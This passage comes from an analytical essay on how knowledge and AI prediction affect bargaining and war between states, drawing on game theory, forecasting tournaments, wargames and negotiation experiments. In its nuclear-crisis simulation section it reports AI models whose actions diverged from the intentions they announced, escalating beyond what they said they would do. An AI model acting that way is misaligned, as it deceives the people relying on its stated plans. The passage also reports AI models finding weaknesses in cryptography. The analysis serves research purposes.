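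The argument fails if the person is wrong about what the forecaster knows. A secret intelligence advantage is therefore worth more than an acknowledged one for predicting military moves, whereas in the earlier bluffing example the informed state did better when its advantage was acknowledged. Scriven advises saving secret information for a very large gain, and the same applies to an offer that would reveal its source.

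In *Scriven on Human Unpredictability* (1966), the philosopher David Lewis and his co-author Richardson found a gap in Scriven's proof. The forecaster has to work out what the other person will calculate, while that person has to work out what the forecaster will calculate, so the more one side calculates, the more the other has to. Either side, if powerful enough, can finish its calculations against any given opponent, but it does not follow that both can finish against each other. Scriven's proof assumes that they can. Without that assumption, he has shown only that every forecaster could meet someone it cannot predict, which is much weaker than showing that someone could escape every forecaster.

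Between states, the reply turns Scriven's problem into a contest of computing power, which an informed state with better AI might win. But a rival that expects to lose this contest can choose at random, which lets it escape prediction half the time with two options and more often with more. Scriven imagined the Soviet Union choosing an American city to bomb when American missile defences could protect only one city and would work there 75% of the time. If the Soviet Union chose at random between New York and Los Angeles, the defence would succeed 37.5% of the time, however well the Americans reasoned about Soviet leaders. Adding three more cities would cut this to 15%.

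### Forecasts that come true after publication

Grunberg and Modigliani, in *The Predictability of Social Events* (1954), and Herbert Simon, in a paper the same year, were more optimistic. They showed that a public forecast can account for its own effects and still come true. Grunberg and Modigliani studied prices, and Simon studied elections in which polls draw voters towards the leading candidate or the underdog.

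Suppose a defender reinforces its border when a published forecast shows that an attack is likely. Without a forecast, the chance of an attack is 60%, and each percentage point in the forecast lowers that chance by half a point. A forecast of 60% would be wrong because publishing it would reduce the chance to 30%, while a forecast of 40% would be right because it would reduce the chance to 40%.

Such a forecast often exists, and it must exist if small changes in the forecast cause only small changes in the outcome. On a square graph with the forecast along the bottom and the resulting outcome up the side, correct forecasts lie on the diagonal, where the two are equal. Because the outcome never jumps, plotting it for every forecast gives an unbroken line from the left edge to the right edge, which must touch the diagonal somewhere. The point where they meet is called a fixed point.

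Scriven objected that real reactions to a forecast can change abruptly. Some voters might desert a candidate once a poll put him above 50%. If a rival attacked whenever the published chance of attack was below 50% and did not attack otherwise, no published figure would be correct. Jordan (1980) found in *On the predictability of economic events* that even in otherwise well-behaved economies, a correct public forecast may not exist unless it uses only a very narrow class of data.

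A forecaster may also fail to find a correct forecast when one exists. Palacio-Vera (2023), in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions*, points out that in Grunberg and Modigliani's model the forecaster must know how far people will believe the forecast. If the defender in the example reacted only half as strongly to the forecast, the correct forecast would be 48% instead of 40%.

Sometimes there are several correct forecasts. Palacio-Vera also models people who do whatever they expect others to do, as in a bank run, and finds that a forecast can come true because they believe it. A forecast of war could do the same. Suppose both armies mobilise if the published chance of war is above 50%, and mobilisation raises the true chance from 10% to 95%. Forecasts of 10% and 95% would both be correct. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner distinguish learning about the world from steering it towards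 outcomes that are easier to predict. A forecaster judged only on accuracy would do better here by publishing 95%, because the less likely outcome would then happen one time in twenty instead of one in ten.

An informed state can avoid these effects by keeping its forecast private, as long as its actions do not reveal it.

### Learning from past behaviour

States that deal with each other repeatedly can fail to learn each other's habits, even when both are perfectly rational. Foster and Young (2001) proved this in *On the Impossibility of Predicting the Behavior of Rational Agents*. In their example, two people play matching pennies every day for snacks and drinks, and neither knows how much the other likes each prize.

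Suppose the woman, who wants the pennies to differ, expects the man to choose heads with probability 0.127. She would choose at random only if heads and tails were worth exactly the same to her, which would require her tastes to satisfy a precise equation. The probability that they do is zero, so she will definitely choose one side. If the man predicts which, he will definitely choose the same side. But if she predicts that, she will switch and his prediction will be wrong, so they cannot both be predicting well.

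The general theorem covers two-player games in which one side's gain is almost exactly the other's loss and any fixed choice would be easy to exploit. The players may be patient or impatient and may learn by any method that uses only each other's observed actions. With probability one, at least one player never learns to predict, meaning that its average error does not shrink to zero. Foster and Young say that forecasts are badly wrong "a positive fraction of the time", which need not be most of the time. For a much wider class of games, they prove only that there is some chance of such a failure.

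Kalai and Lehrer showed in 1993 that players learn to predict each other if their initial beliefs give some weight, however small, to the strategy the other player uses. Critics replied that this condition is hard to guarantee when each side's strategy depends on its forecast of the other.

An informed state could still predict its rival under Foster and Young's result, which requires only one player to fail at prediction. That player could always be the rival. A state that reads its rival's plans can also base its forecasts on more than observed actions, though the rival can respond by making fewer plans that are worth reading. In Reny and Robson's model, from *Reinterpreting Mixed Strategy Equilibria*, each player thinks its opponent may have found out its strategy, and so has a reason to randomise on purpose.

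### Predicting moves and predicting acceptance

These limits matter most when the rival gains by being unpredictable. It gains a lot when choosing where to land troops, but usually nothing once it has an acceptable offer. Suppose war is worth 0.2 to the rival, and the informed state offers 0.22, expecting it to accept. If the rival refused just to prove the forecast wrong, it would lose 0.02. Scriven's argument does not apply here, because the rival cares more about the terms than about escaping prediction.

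Schelling similarly distinguishes games of pure conflict, where players randomise to hide their moves, from games where they also have interests in common and often want the other side to anticipate them correctly. A government fighting a limited war may want the enemy to know the limits it will observe, while sending out its aircraft at random within them.

Before the offer, the rival has a reason to hide its reservation point, because it could then collect an information rent. Choosing where to attack by coin toss would not help it do this, because the toss hides only the choice of target and does not change what war is worth to the rival. If the informed state already knows that value, it can predict whether the rival will accept an offer without knowing where the rival would attack if talks failed.

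Acceptance is harder to predict when the rival does not know what war is worth to it. In the earlier example where the informed state could not prove its forecast, the rival refused 60% of low offers because it could not otherwise deter a bluff. The informed state could predict that rate, but not whether the rival would refuse a particular offer.

Unpredictable military moves affect the terms of a deal because they affect each side's chance of winning, but they need not prevent a deal. Two governments can agree that a landing would succeed nine times in ten even if neither knows which beach the attacker would choose.

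Surprise attack can be a greater obstacle to peace. In the earlier example of a first-strike advantage, the two sides needed shares of at least 0.75 and 0.35, which added up to more than there was to divide. Suppose the informed state could always detect an attack in time to prepare, so that the rival's chance of winning by striking first fell from 0.45 to 0.3. The rival would then need only 0.2, and neither side would have a reason to attack if a settlement gave the informed state between 0.75 and 0.8. The informed state would have to observe the rival's preparations, because the rival could make the date of an attack unpredictable by choosing it at random.

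### Deliberate irrationality and random devices

A rival might try to make its response to offers unpredictable, for instance by having its leader act irrationally. Suppose war is worth 0.6 to the informed state and 0.2 to the rival, but there is some chance that the rival's leader will angrily reject any offer below 0.3 and fight. If the informed state offers 0.3, it keeps 0.7 for certain. If it offers 0.2, it keeps 0.8 when the leader stays calm and gets 0.6 from war when he does not. It therefore offers 0.3 only if it thinks the leader is more likely than not to react angrily to 0.2.

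If the chance of rage is 30%, the informed state offers 0.2 and war follows 30% of the time. The rival gets 0.2 either way, which is no more than it would get with a leader who was always calm. A moderately erratic leader therefore raises the risk of war without winning better terms.

Good intelligence also makes irrationality harder to fake. If an informed state overhears the leader admitting to his aides that he is pretending, it will offer 0.2. A leader who really would refuse anything below 0.3 gets 0.3, but he is predictable and simply has a higher reservation point than the costs of war would suggest. A contributor to the online discussion *Agent-Simulates-Predictor Variant of the Prisoner's Dilemma* makes a related point about Chicken, the game in which two drivers speed towards each other and the first to swerve loses. A rock resting on the accelerator would beat any intelligent driver,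 but a person who tries to become as stupid as a rock has the same difficulty as anyone else trying to commit in advance.

The rival could also use a random device to decide whether to refuse. Schelling showed that a threat of shared harm can work even if it is not certain to be carried out, and that a lower chance of carrying it out reduces the expected damage if the threat fails. In this example, the informed state would offer 0.3 if the rival randomly refused any lower offer slightly more than half the time.

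But the rival would have little reason to follow the device. A general who rolls a die to choose among ten equally good beaches loses nothing by following the result. If a government followed the device and refused 0.22, it would end up fighting a war worth only 0.2, so it does better to ignore the device and accept. An informed state that understands this will offer 0.22 and expect the rival to accept.

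Delegating the decision to people partly solves this problem, because they may want to refuse. Suppose the rival has five ministers and lets one of them, chosen at random, answer the offer. Three would rather fight than accept less than 0.3, while the other two would accept as little as 0.2. If the rival picks the minister after the offer, the informed state offers 0.3 and there is no war. If the rival picks beforehand and the informed state learns who it is, it offers that minister the least he would accept, and the rival gets only 0.26 on average. If only two ministers held out for 0.3 and the rival picked after the offer, the informed state would offer 0.2, and war would follow two times in five. Even with three, the random choice helps the rival only if the government cannot take back the decision after seeing who was chosen.

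## How well AI systems predict states and their leaders

The worked examples assume that the informed state has knowledge of its rival, without explaining where that knowledge comes from. AI might supply some of it by forecasting from public information, simulating a foreign government, or helping to break the encryption on that government's messages. It might also help a state bargain better with what it already knows. Evidence on all four uses has grown quickly since 2025, but little of it concerns real governments.

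### Forecasting tournaments

AI systems now forecast about as well as the best human forecasters on the questions used in public tournaments. One such tournament, ForecastBench, compares them with superforecasters, people with outstanding records in earlier tournaments. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that entries from Cassi AI, xAI and Google DeepMind were statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters.

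Half of each ForecastBench score comes from questions that software generates from data series, such as share prices, economic statistics and records of political violence. The other half comes from questions on prediction platforms, many of which concern one-off events. AI systems caught up with superforecasters on the data questions in May. On the platform questions, superforecasters still had a clear lead in April. According to Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)*, they scored as well as someone who always gave an 80% chance to what turned out to happen, compared with 76% for the best AI system. By July, Cassi AI's system ranked above the superforecasters' median forecast.

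Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the human data in this comparison date from 2024. Good Judgment sells human forecasts, but the objection is fair, and the Institute says its estimate of how superforecasters would do today grows less reliable with time. The forecasting platform Metaculus avoids the problem by giving people and AI systems the same questions at the same time. In its spring 2026 tournament, ten professional forecasters and a team of leading bots both answered 99 questions. On a scale where zero means equal accuracy, the bots scored −1.25, a gap small enough to be due to chance. They had scored −20.03 in the second quarter of 2025. Individually, nine of the ten professionals still finished ahead of every bot.

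Neither contest shows how well AI predicts decisions by governments. Metaculus lists politics, geopolitics, elections and law among its 17 question categories, but neither it nor the Institute's announcement gives the number of questions in each. Good Judgment describes only some of ForecastBench's platform questions as novel geopolitical ones. Others are about things like casualty totals or commodity prices. A decision to invade may depend on one person, whereas a casualty total depends on thousands of people, whose actions partly average out.

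Some of the AI systems' accuracy also comes from copying market forecasts. When the organisers gave GPT-4.5, an OpenAI model, the current market forecasts, it submitted exactly the market's figure on 26 of 122 questions. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) calculated that by 11 August none of the 527 forecasters in ForecastBench, including the superforecasters, had reliably beaten the market price. Copying a good price is a sensible way to forecast, but no public market prices the terms a foreign cabinet would secretly accept.

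Both sides in a dispute could buy the same forecasting system. Forecasts from public information give a state an advantage only if its rival lacks or ignores them.

### Simulated nuclear crises

*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) tested how well AI systems predict deliberate choices, although the choices were those of other AI systems. Three language models, OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash, played the leaders of rival nuclear powers. Each pair met in six games and each model played a copy of itself once, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. On every turn, each model forecast its opponent's next move, announced what it would do itself, and then chose an action without seeing the opponent's choice. Each action had a score for how far it escalated the conflict, with the use of tactical nuclear weapons starting at 450 and all-out nuclear war at 1,000.

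In games without a deadline, Claude's forecasts missed by an average of 85 points, GPT-5.2's by 97 and Gemini's by 149. GPT-5.2 tended to underestimate its opponents' aggression. Overall, the models did what they announced about 70% of the time. Claude and GPT-5.2 did so 72–75% of the time, and Gemini only 50%.

An average error can hide a large miss. If nineteen forecasts miss by 40 points and one misses by 940, the average error is still 85, but the large miss may come on the turn when the opponent uses nuclear weapons. Payne found such misses in the games with a deadline. GPT-5.2 was cautious in its four games without a deadline against the other models, and lost them all. With a deadline, it won six out of eight. In one game with a deadline, GPT-5.2 had shown restraint for 18 turns, and Gemini forecast that it would make an all-out conventional effort on the last turn. GPT-5.2 chose a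 nuclear campaign instead, and one of the game's random accidents turned it into all-out nuclear war. In another, Claude was close to victory and took an unfulfilled nuclear threat as a sign that GPT-5.2's resolve was weakening. GPT-5.2 then escalated and won.

A record of honesty was also an unreliable guide to later actions. Claude's actions matched its announcements 84% of the time when the stakes were low, but once a crisis turned nuclear, most of its actions went further than it had announced.

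An informed state learns how its rival behaves in ordinary times, but the rival may behave differently when faced with a harsh demand with a deadline. This is a problem if the state wants to use its forecasts to drive a hard bargain.

The games are weaker evidence of whether a rival would accept an offer. The ladder included eight ways to concede, from a minimal concession to complete surrender, and no model ever chose one, although governments often make concessions. The lack of concessions may also come from the design of the game. In *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, League and Dawson (2026) simulated a border crisis between two nuclear powers in which AI players kept finding ways out of the crisis, even after one side received extra nuclear weapons. The players used nuclear weapons only when the designers told one side to settle the dispute on its own terms. League and Dawson ran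 each version only a few times, and their players could write their own moves, so the cause remains uncertain. But if a simulated rival's behaviour depends this heavily on its assigned goal, the informed state can't run a useful simulation without already knowing the real rival's goal, which is a large part of what it wanted to find out.

### An AI-played Russia

In November 2025, the National Security Institute at George Mason University ran a wargame in which an off-the-shelf version of ChatGPT played Russia against fifteen NATO defence attachés and senior military representatives (Wolfe 2026, *Playing the Adversary*). In the scenario, a Russian drilling platform anchors in Norway's economic zone near Svalbard under naval escort. The game's five turns covered about a day. The organisers' instructions to the AI included a weight for each Russian institution and a penalty for escalation.

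When Norway tried to board the platform, the simulated Russia blocked the way with armed coast guard vessels and protested to the UN Security Council. It also banned exports of Arctic crude oil, released staged footage of the boarding, and began deniable undersea operations. The attachés and a group of outside experts on Russia found its behaviour coherent and mostly recognisable, but too rational. It never threatened to use nuclear weapons, had one leader contact another directly, or reacted out of proportion. Wolfe attributes this partly to the penalty for escalation and partly to instructions that described Russia's institutions but not how Putin personally makes decisions.

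The experts judged plausibility without a real Russian decision to compare with the AI's, so the game can't show whether the AI would have predicted one. In bargaining, a simulation that is too rational can make a rival look readier to settle than it is. Suppose a simulation puts the rival's reservation point at 0.15, give or take 0.02, but leaves out the 0.05 that its leader would give up to avoid humiliation. The informed state offers 0.17 and expects the leader to accept, but his true reservation point is between 0.18 and 0.22, so he fights.

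Cohen (2026), in *Don't Hold Your Breath on AI-Driven Wargaming*, doubts that language models will ever stand in for particular people. Human players have grudges and personal preferences, and they forget things in ways nobody has documented. Wolfe suggests giving future AI adversaries a profile of the leader, covering his tolerance for risk and what provokes him. This seems worth trying for a leader whom outsiders have watched for decades. But someone has to know him well enough to write the profile, and no profile written beforehand would contain a decision like Truman's to intervene in Korea.

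### Stronger and weaker bargaining agents

Several experiments have measured how much a better AI negotiator gains. In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), 69 of the company's employees let AI agents buy and sell their belongings for them. In two of the four runs, each person had an even chance of getting the weaker Claude Haiku 4.5 instead of the stronger Claude Opus 4.5. For the same item, the stronger agent got $2.68 more as a seller and paid $2.45 less as a buyer, differences of 12–13% of the average price of about $20. People with the weaker agent didn't seem to notice, and rated their deals as fair as everyone else did.

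In *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, Liang and Xu (2026) ran 9,840 negotiations in which the buyer knew more about demand than the seller. When a stronger and a weaker model from the same company bargained, swapping their roles shifted the split of the gains by about 17 percentage points. In the running example, the bargaining range is 0.25 wide on average, so a shift of that size would be worth about 0.04 of the prize. Knowing the rival's exact cost of war was worth nearly three times as much in that example.

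When the models came from different companies, a model's strength did not reliably predict its share of the gains. Alibaba's strongest model kept only 27% of the gains when it sold to its competitors' best models. The level of patience set in each agent's instructions affected the division more than anything else the researchers varied. An agent's role can also matter. In *The Automated but Risky Game* (2025), the choice of model mattered much more for the seller than for the buyer. When a weak model was selling, the best and worst buyers got average discounts only 2.6 percentage points apart.

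These advantages come from skill, whereas the informed state's advantage is supposed to come from knowledge. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) separated skill from knowledge in *TERMS-Bench* by having 13 AI agents haggle with a simulated opponent whose limit the researchers knew. The leading models closed nearly every possible deal but differed in how much of the bargaining range they won. In some trials the researchers told an agent the opponent's limit, so any remaining shortfall from the best possible strategy would be due to poor bargaining, not missing information. A state making a take-it-or-leave-it offer only has to name the right figure, but one facing several rounds of talks may need a skilled negotiator as well as good intelligence.

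### Codebreaking

Interception has brought governments closer to full knowledge of a rival than forecasting has. In 1921 Yardley's bureau could read Tokyo's fallback positions, so Hughes didn't have to predict them. Modern encryption makes reading a rival's messages much harder, but AI has begun to find weaknesses in it.

Anthropic and OpenAI announced in a joint statement on 5 December that researchers at each company, working separately, had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models (Anthropic 2026). The weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics and have always been there. According to the statement, they pose no immediate threat to the public and don't affect the newer post-quantum standards, which are meant to withstand quantum computers. The companies reported the weaknesses to the US government, restricted access to the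 findings and are keeping their methods secret. They plan to move their own systems to the new standards by the first half of 2027, several years earlier than they had planned.

The companies have not broken the encryption, but VandeHei (2026), in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, reports that they believe they plausibly could with enough computing power. The government asked them to pause this work, and some intelligence officials fear that China could steal it. Earlier results were more limited. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described attacks on HAWK, a method for signing messages, and on a shortened version of AES, a very common cipher. Neither attack affected any system in use.

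A state that could break today's encryption could also read old messages. *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026) quotes a 2 December advisory in which the US National Security Agency warned that adversaries already collect encrypted information to decrypt later. Cables from five years ago could show how far a rival had retreated from positions it once called final and which of its threats had been bluffs, though they wouldn't reveal its current fallback position. The rival can change its encryption to protect future messages, but not those already recorded.

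The NSA's advice went to the operators of national security systems, so the danger extends beyond shopping and banking. Otto (2026), in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*, reports that researchers expect the attacks to improve. The public warnings should shorten the time anyone has to exploit the weaknesses, since they prompt every government to change its encryption. They also give other governments reason to suspect that Washington, which had known about the weaknesses for months, has an intelligence advantage from reading their messages, even if it has none.

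### Estimating what a rival would accept

AI has matched expert forecasters on public questions, played a plausible adversary, and negotiated better prices against weaker agents. The claim that AI could read a rival's encrypted messages on a large scale is still an extrapolation, though it is now based on specific mathematical findings. There is much less evidence that AI can work out the worst deal a particular government would accept, which is what matters most in the bargaining model.

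Estimates of a rival's reservation point are hard to check. A tournament can score a forecast of an event because the event either happens by a certain date or doesn't, but a reservation point is seldom revealed. If a rival accepts an offer of 0.2, its reservation point was 0.2 or lower, so estimates of 0.05 and 0.19 both look right. A refusal shows only that the reservation point was higher than the offer, and it may start a war. AI developers therefore get little feedback that would help them improve these estimates.

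Old negotiations could provide a partial test. Researchers could give an AI system only what was public in November 1921 and ask it to predict Japan's fallback positions at the Washington Naval Conference. Current models were probably trained on histories of the conference, so a fair test would need a model trained only on earlier text, or negotiations whose records are still closed. Companies and trade unions could also write down their true limits and seal them before their talks began. This would produce many more cases, but none in which failure to agree could lead to war.

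## Whether transparency makes a weaker state's commitments credible

Even if an informed state works out exactly what its rival would accept, the rival can change what it will accept by making itself unable to give way. Schelling (1956), in *An Essay on Bargaining*, argued that the power to constrain an opponent may depend on the power to bind oneself. He wrote that "weakness is often strength" and denied that being more intelligent, more skilled in debate or militarily stronger always helps a bargainer.

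One of his examples is a man who would pay up to $20,000 for a house but wants it for $16,000. If he says that $16,000 is his limit, the seller has no reason to believe him. So he makes an enforceable $5,000 bet with a third person that he won't pay more than $16,000. Paying even $17,000 would now cost him $22,000, more than the house is worth to him. If the seller knows about the bet and would rather sell for $16,000 than not sell, he accepts that price, but if he doesn't know about it, he holds out for more and the sale falls through.

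The bet is a binding commitment, which removes the buyer's freedom to give way later. Such a commitment works only if the other side sees it, so a closely watched rival might seem well placed to make one.

### The paradox of omniscience

*The Paradox of Omniscience and the Theory of Moves* (Brams 1983) describes games in which a player suffers from foreseeing everything. In one of these games, Chicken, each driver ranks driving straight while the other swerves as 4 (best), both swerving as 3, swerving alone as 2, and a crash as 1. Suppose driver A can perfectly foresee driver B's choice, and B knows this. If B swerves, A will go straight, which leaves B with 2. If B goes straight, A will swerve to avoid a crash, which gives B 4. B therefore goes straight, and A ends up with 2.

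Foresight does not have to be perfect for this to happen. *Stabilizing Unstable Outcomes in Prediction Games* (Brams and Kilgour 2017) gives a method for finding how accurate it must be. If each outcome's value equals its rank, going straight is the better choice whenever the forecaster is right more than half the time. The required accuracy rises as the crash gets worse. If a crash is worth −100 instead of 1, the forecaster has to be right more than 98% of the time for going straight to be the better choice.

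The paradox also depends on what the forecaster would do when defied. In Chicken, it prefers to give way. Brams and Kilgour argue that the Cuban missile crisis was a different game, because Kennedy would have preferred an air strike to leaving the Soviet missiles in place. A player that expects such an opponent to foresee its defiance also expects the opponent to retaliate, so it compromises.

Brams thought a forecaster could escape the paradox if the rules let both players move again after their first choices. The philosopher Jeff Jordan disagrees, and argues in *Game theory and omniscience* (2023) that there is no escape in what he calls normal games.

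### A rival bound to refuse anything below 0.39

Bargaining over an offer differs from Chicken because a rival that expects an offer slightly above its reservation point of 0.2 wants to accept it, whereas a driver who expects the other to swerve wants to go straight. The rival therefore gains nothing from the informed state's foresight unless it first binds itself.

Suppose the rival commits, before the informed state makes its offer, to fight unless it gets at least 0.39. The informed state expects 0.6 from war but keeps 0.61 if it offers 0.39, so it makes that offer. There is no war, and the rival nearly doubles its share.

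If the informed state fails to notice the commitment, it offers 0.2 and the rival refuses. The war leaves the informed state 0.2 worse off than the settlement it expected. The rival loses nothing, because war is also worth 0.2 to it. Since the informed state offers only the least its rival would accept without the commitment, the rival has no reason to avoid this risk. If the informed state usually offered 0.25 instead, the rival would bind itself only if it thought the informed state had more than a 26% chance of noticing.

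An informed state may also be only partly convinced that its rival is bound. If the rival is bound, conceding 0.39 gains the informed state 0.01 compared with war. If the rival is not bound, the concession wastes 0.19. The informed state should therefore concede 0.39 only if it is at least 95% sure that the rival is bound. It would concede 0.25 if it were only 25% sure. The rival can therefore demand more when its commitment is more visible.

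The weaker state would also win 0.39 by using a random device that made refusal 96% likely. *Leadership with commitment to mixed strategies* (von Stengel and Zamir, 2004) proves more generally that a player who can visibly commit to such odds does at least as well as it would if both sides chose at the same time.

### How large the penalty must be

Governments usually commit themselves by making it politically damaging to back down. Suppose the rival's government would lose support worth 0.1 if it accepted less than a minimum it had publicly declared. If it declares a minimum of 0.3, it prefers war to any smaller offer, so it gets 0.3.

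If the rival declares 0.39 instead, it gains nothing, because an informed state that knows the size of the penalty still offers 0.3. The rival accepts, suffers the penalty and is left with 0.2. To hold out for 0.39, the rival would need a penalty of at least 0.19, nearly as much as the two sides' combined costs of war.

Intelligence on a rival's domestic politics helps a state measure such penalties. Reading the rival's messages can show that a claimed constraint is false, as it did for Hughes in 1921, or real, as it did for Britain in 1930.

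Transparency can also help the informed state undo a real commitment. Schelling pointed out that the seller of the house could pay the third person to cancel the bet. If the seller threatened to accept $16,000 unless the bet was canceled, the third person would collect nothing by refusing, so a modest sum should be enough. An informed state could similarly buy off the faction whose opposition keeps its rival from conceding. Schelling also suggested helping an opponent reinterpret its commitment so that it can concede without appearing to. Knowing what the rival's public cares about would help the informed state find the right wording.

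### Errors in observing a commitment

Bagwell (1995) found in *Commitment and observability in games* that even a slight error in observing the first mover's choice eliminates the advantage of moving first. His reasoning applies to the running example if the rival loses a little, say 0.01, by binding itself and the informed state's observations are right 99% of the time.

If the informed state is certain that the rival will bind itself, it dismisses any contrary observation as a mistake and offers 0.39 whatever it sees. The rival then does better by 0.01 if it does not bind itself. If the informed state is certain that the rival will not bind itself, it dismisses any sign of a commitment and offers 0.2, so the rival gains nothing by making one. If neither side randomises, the only equilibrium is therefore that the rival does not bind itself and is offered 0.2.

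Van Damme and Hurkens (1997), in *Games with Imperfectly Observable Commitment*, replied that Bagwell's claim depends on ruling out random choices. Once the players can randomise, his game also has an equilibrium close to full commitment. The running example has two further equilibria:

| Equilibrium | Rival binds itself | State offers 0.39 if it sees a commitment | State offers 0.39 if it sees none | Chance of war | Rival's payoff |
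|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No commitment | Never | Never | Never | 0 | 0.20 |
| Occasional commitment | 16% | 5% | Never | 15% | 0.20 |
| Almost certain commitment | 99.9% | Always | 95% | Below 0.1% | 0.38 |

In the middle row, the informed state usually disbelieves what it sees, and offering 0.2 when the rival has bound itself is usually a mistake. In the last row, the informed state concedes so readily that the rival gets nearly the full benefit of its commitment. Turocy (2016), in *Finding all equilibria of a two-player game*, calculated that in Bagwell's example an equilibrium of this kind exists as long as the observer is right at least 75% of the time.

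Theory doesn't settle which equilibrium people will reach, but an experiment gives some evidence. Huck and Müller (1998), in *Perfect versus imperfect observability*, had students play a game like Bagwell's for five rounds, with a new partner each time. When the second player's information was wrong 1% of the time, 13 of the 20 first movers chose the committed move in the first round and 19 did so in the last. With a 10% error rate, the number rose from 7 to 14. Slight errors did not destroy the value of commitment for players who had time to learn, but governments facing a rare crisis have little chance to learn, so they are more like the students in the first round.

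### When looking has a price

Morgan and Várdy raise a similar problem in *The Fragility of Commitment*, which shows that in many standard games even a small cost of observing a commitment destroys the value of making it. An informed state that is certain of its rival's commitment has no reason to bear that cost, and if the rival expects no check, it has no reason to bind itself.

Random choices can restore the advantage of commitment here too. Suppose a perfectly accurate check reduces the informed state's payoff by 0.001. In one equilibrium, the informed state checks about one time in nineteen and otherwise offers 0.39 without checking, while the rival binds itself 99.5% of the time. Rare checks are enough because the rival gains so little by cheating. Pelosse finds in *Sequential Contests When the Precision of Observation Is Endogenous* that commitment can also keep its value when the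 observer chooses how precisely to look.

Solan and Yariv (1998), in *Games with Espionage*, let players buy unreliable reports on how their opponents have decided to respond. In one game, an established firm can either fight a newcomer or make room for it. When spying is cheap enough, some established firms decide to fight and others to make room. The published version, *Games with espionage* (2004), adds that in games where each player has two choices, the price of the information affects only whether a player buys it, and a player who buys it acts as if the report were certainly true. A state that behaved this way would sometimes conclude that a committed rival was not committed, even though its spying was worth the price on average.

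*Induced Price Leadership and (Counter-)Spying Rivals’ Play under Incomplete Information* (Fan, Jun and Wolfstetter, 2019), a study of firms that spy on each other's prices, distinguishes spying on a rival's characteristics from spying on its actions. Learning about a rival's characteristics improves predictions of its behaviour, while learning about its actions changes the order of play, because the observed firm in effect moves first. The same distinction explains why intelligence can both help and hurt the informed state. A state that learns its rival's cost of war can take the information rent, but if it sees that the rival has bound itself, it has to make a better offer.

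Fan and colleagues also find that spying remains useful despite small errors when the observed firm's costs are private. Its competitor cannot work out the firm's price without looking, so it pays attention to what it sees. A state unsure whether its rival has the political support to bind itself would have the same reason to pay attention to what it observes.

### Refusing to look

The informed state might do better if it could not see its rival's commitments and the rival knew this. *Bayesian Elicitation* (2019) proves that in simple games where one player sends a signal and the other chooses between two responses, limiting what it sees can help the second player as much as committing to a response.

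Schelling observed, however, that being out of town when the messenger arrives does no good if the sender has already committed to the threat, so the informed state has to make its ignorance known before the rival binds itself. It also has to leave the rival something to lose, because a rival that expects only 0.2 from a deal may as well bind itself and hope that the informed state is looking after all.

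A state known for superior intelligence would have trouble convincing anyone that it had stopped looking for a rival's commitments. It would also want to keep reading the rival's cables to learn the rival's reservation point, and the same cables may reveal the commitment. If the rival announces its commitment in a public speech, the informed state can hardly avoid hearing about it.

### Races to commit first

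The informed state can also bind itself. A take-it-or-leave-it offer requires this, since the rival must believe that no better offer will follow. Schelling argued that when both sides know each other's limits and can make absolute commitments, the first firm offer wins. Both sides therefore have reason to commit quickly. If they negotiate by letter, each may sign a final demand before the other's arrives, leaving both stuck with incompatible demands.

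Suppose the informed state can bind itself to offer no more than 0.21, and the rival can bind itself to accept no less than 0.39. They settle on 0.3 if neither does so and fight if both do. If neither can see whether the other has bound itself, this game of Chicken has an equilibrium in which each side binds itself 90% of the time and war follows 81% of the time. With more modest limits of 0.25 and 0.35, each side binds itself half the time and the chance of war falls to 25%. More extreme commitments make war more likely because they leave the other side little to gain by not binding itself.

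Good intelligence can prevent this kind of war, but the informed state may end up with a worse settlement, because it gives way when it sees that its rival has bound itself. Schelling noted that a bargainer known to be unable to receive messages has an advantage, because the other side's commitment cannot deter it.

A better-informed state may learn from a draft law or a cabinet minute that its rival is about to bind itself to a demand, and can then commit first. A rival that expects this has reason to act sooner and keep its preparations secret. Both sides may then fix their demands before they understand the dispute, when they are more likely to demand too much.

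### Commitments with conditions

A less dangerous kind of commitment depends on what the other side commits to. Open-source game theory studies players that can read each other's decision rules, as one computer program might read another's source code. Its best-known example is a program for the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which each player gains by betraying the other, but both do better if both cooperate than if both betray. The program cooperates if the other player's code is identical to its own and otherwise betrays. If both players submit it, they cooperate, and neither can gain by switching to another program.

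*Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment* (2025) points out that no one-sided commitment would bring about cooperation in this game, and warns that revealing source code may be impractical. In Chicken, being readable can be a disadvantage. One of the programs in *Modal Chicken* always swerves, so any program that can read it can safely go straight. But a program that always goes straight gains from letting its opponent read it.

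DiGiovanni and Clifton (2022), in *Commitment games with conditional information revelation*, extend these ideas to secrets. In their example, a country could avoid a war by proving its strength, but the inspectors it would have to let in would also discover a weak point. Suppose the informed state does not know whether its rival's probability of winning is 0.45 or 0.15, and thinks the two equally likely. War reduces each side's payoff by 0.1. The informed state's best offer is 0.05, which only the weaker type of rival accepts. The stronger type fights, for an expected payoff of 0.35.

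Inspectors could confirm that the rival is strong, and the informed state would then offer 0.35. But they would also learn which of two bases is poorly defended, and a raid on that base would reduce the rival's payoff by 0.05, to 0.3. The rival therefore keeps the inspectors out and goes to war.

In DiGiovanni and Clifton's solution, the rival discloses its secrets only if the informed state has committed to offer a strong rival 0.45 and not to raid the base. A strong rival then gets 0.45 instead of 0.35, and the informed state gets 0.55 instead of the 0.45 it would get from a war against a strong rival. If the rival could prove its strength without revealing the weak point, it would not need this condition. All strong rivals would disclose, so silence would indicate weakness.

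More generally, DiGiovanni and Clifton prove that conditional disclosure can support any feasible outcome in which each side expects at least as much as the others could limit it to. This includes every outcome that wastes nothing, but the theorem does not determine which one the players will choose. Two states could still demand different divisions and race to submit their devices. The solution also requires the stronger state to make a binding promise of restraint, which may be impossible. And a rival cannot trade a secret that the informed state has already discovered.

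Even the ability to disclose can hurt the side that has it. *From Design to Disclosure* (2024) studies cases in which the other side would use what it learned to hold the discloser to its minimum payoff. In some equilibria, the discloser does worse than it would with no evidence to show.

### Which devices would bind a state

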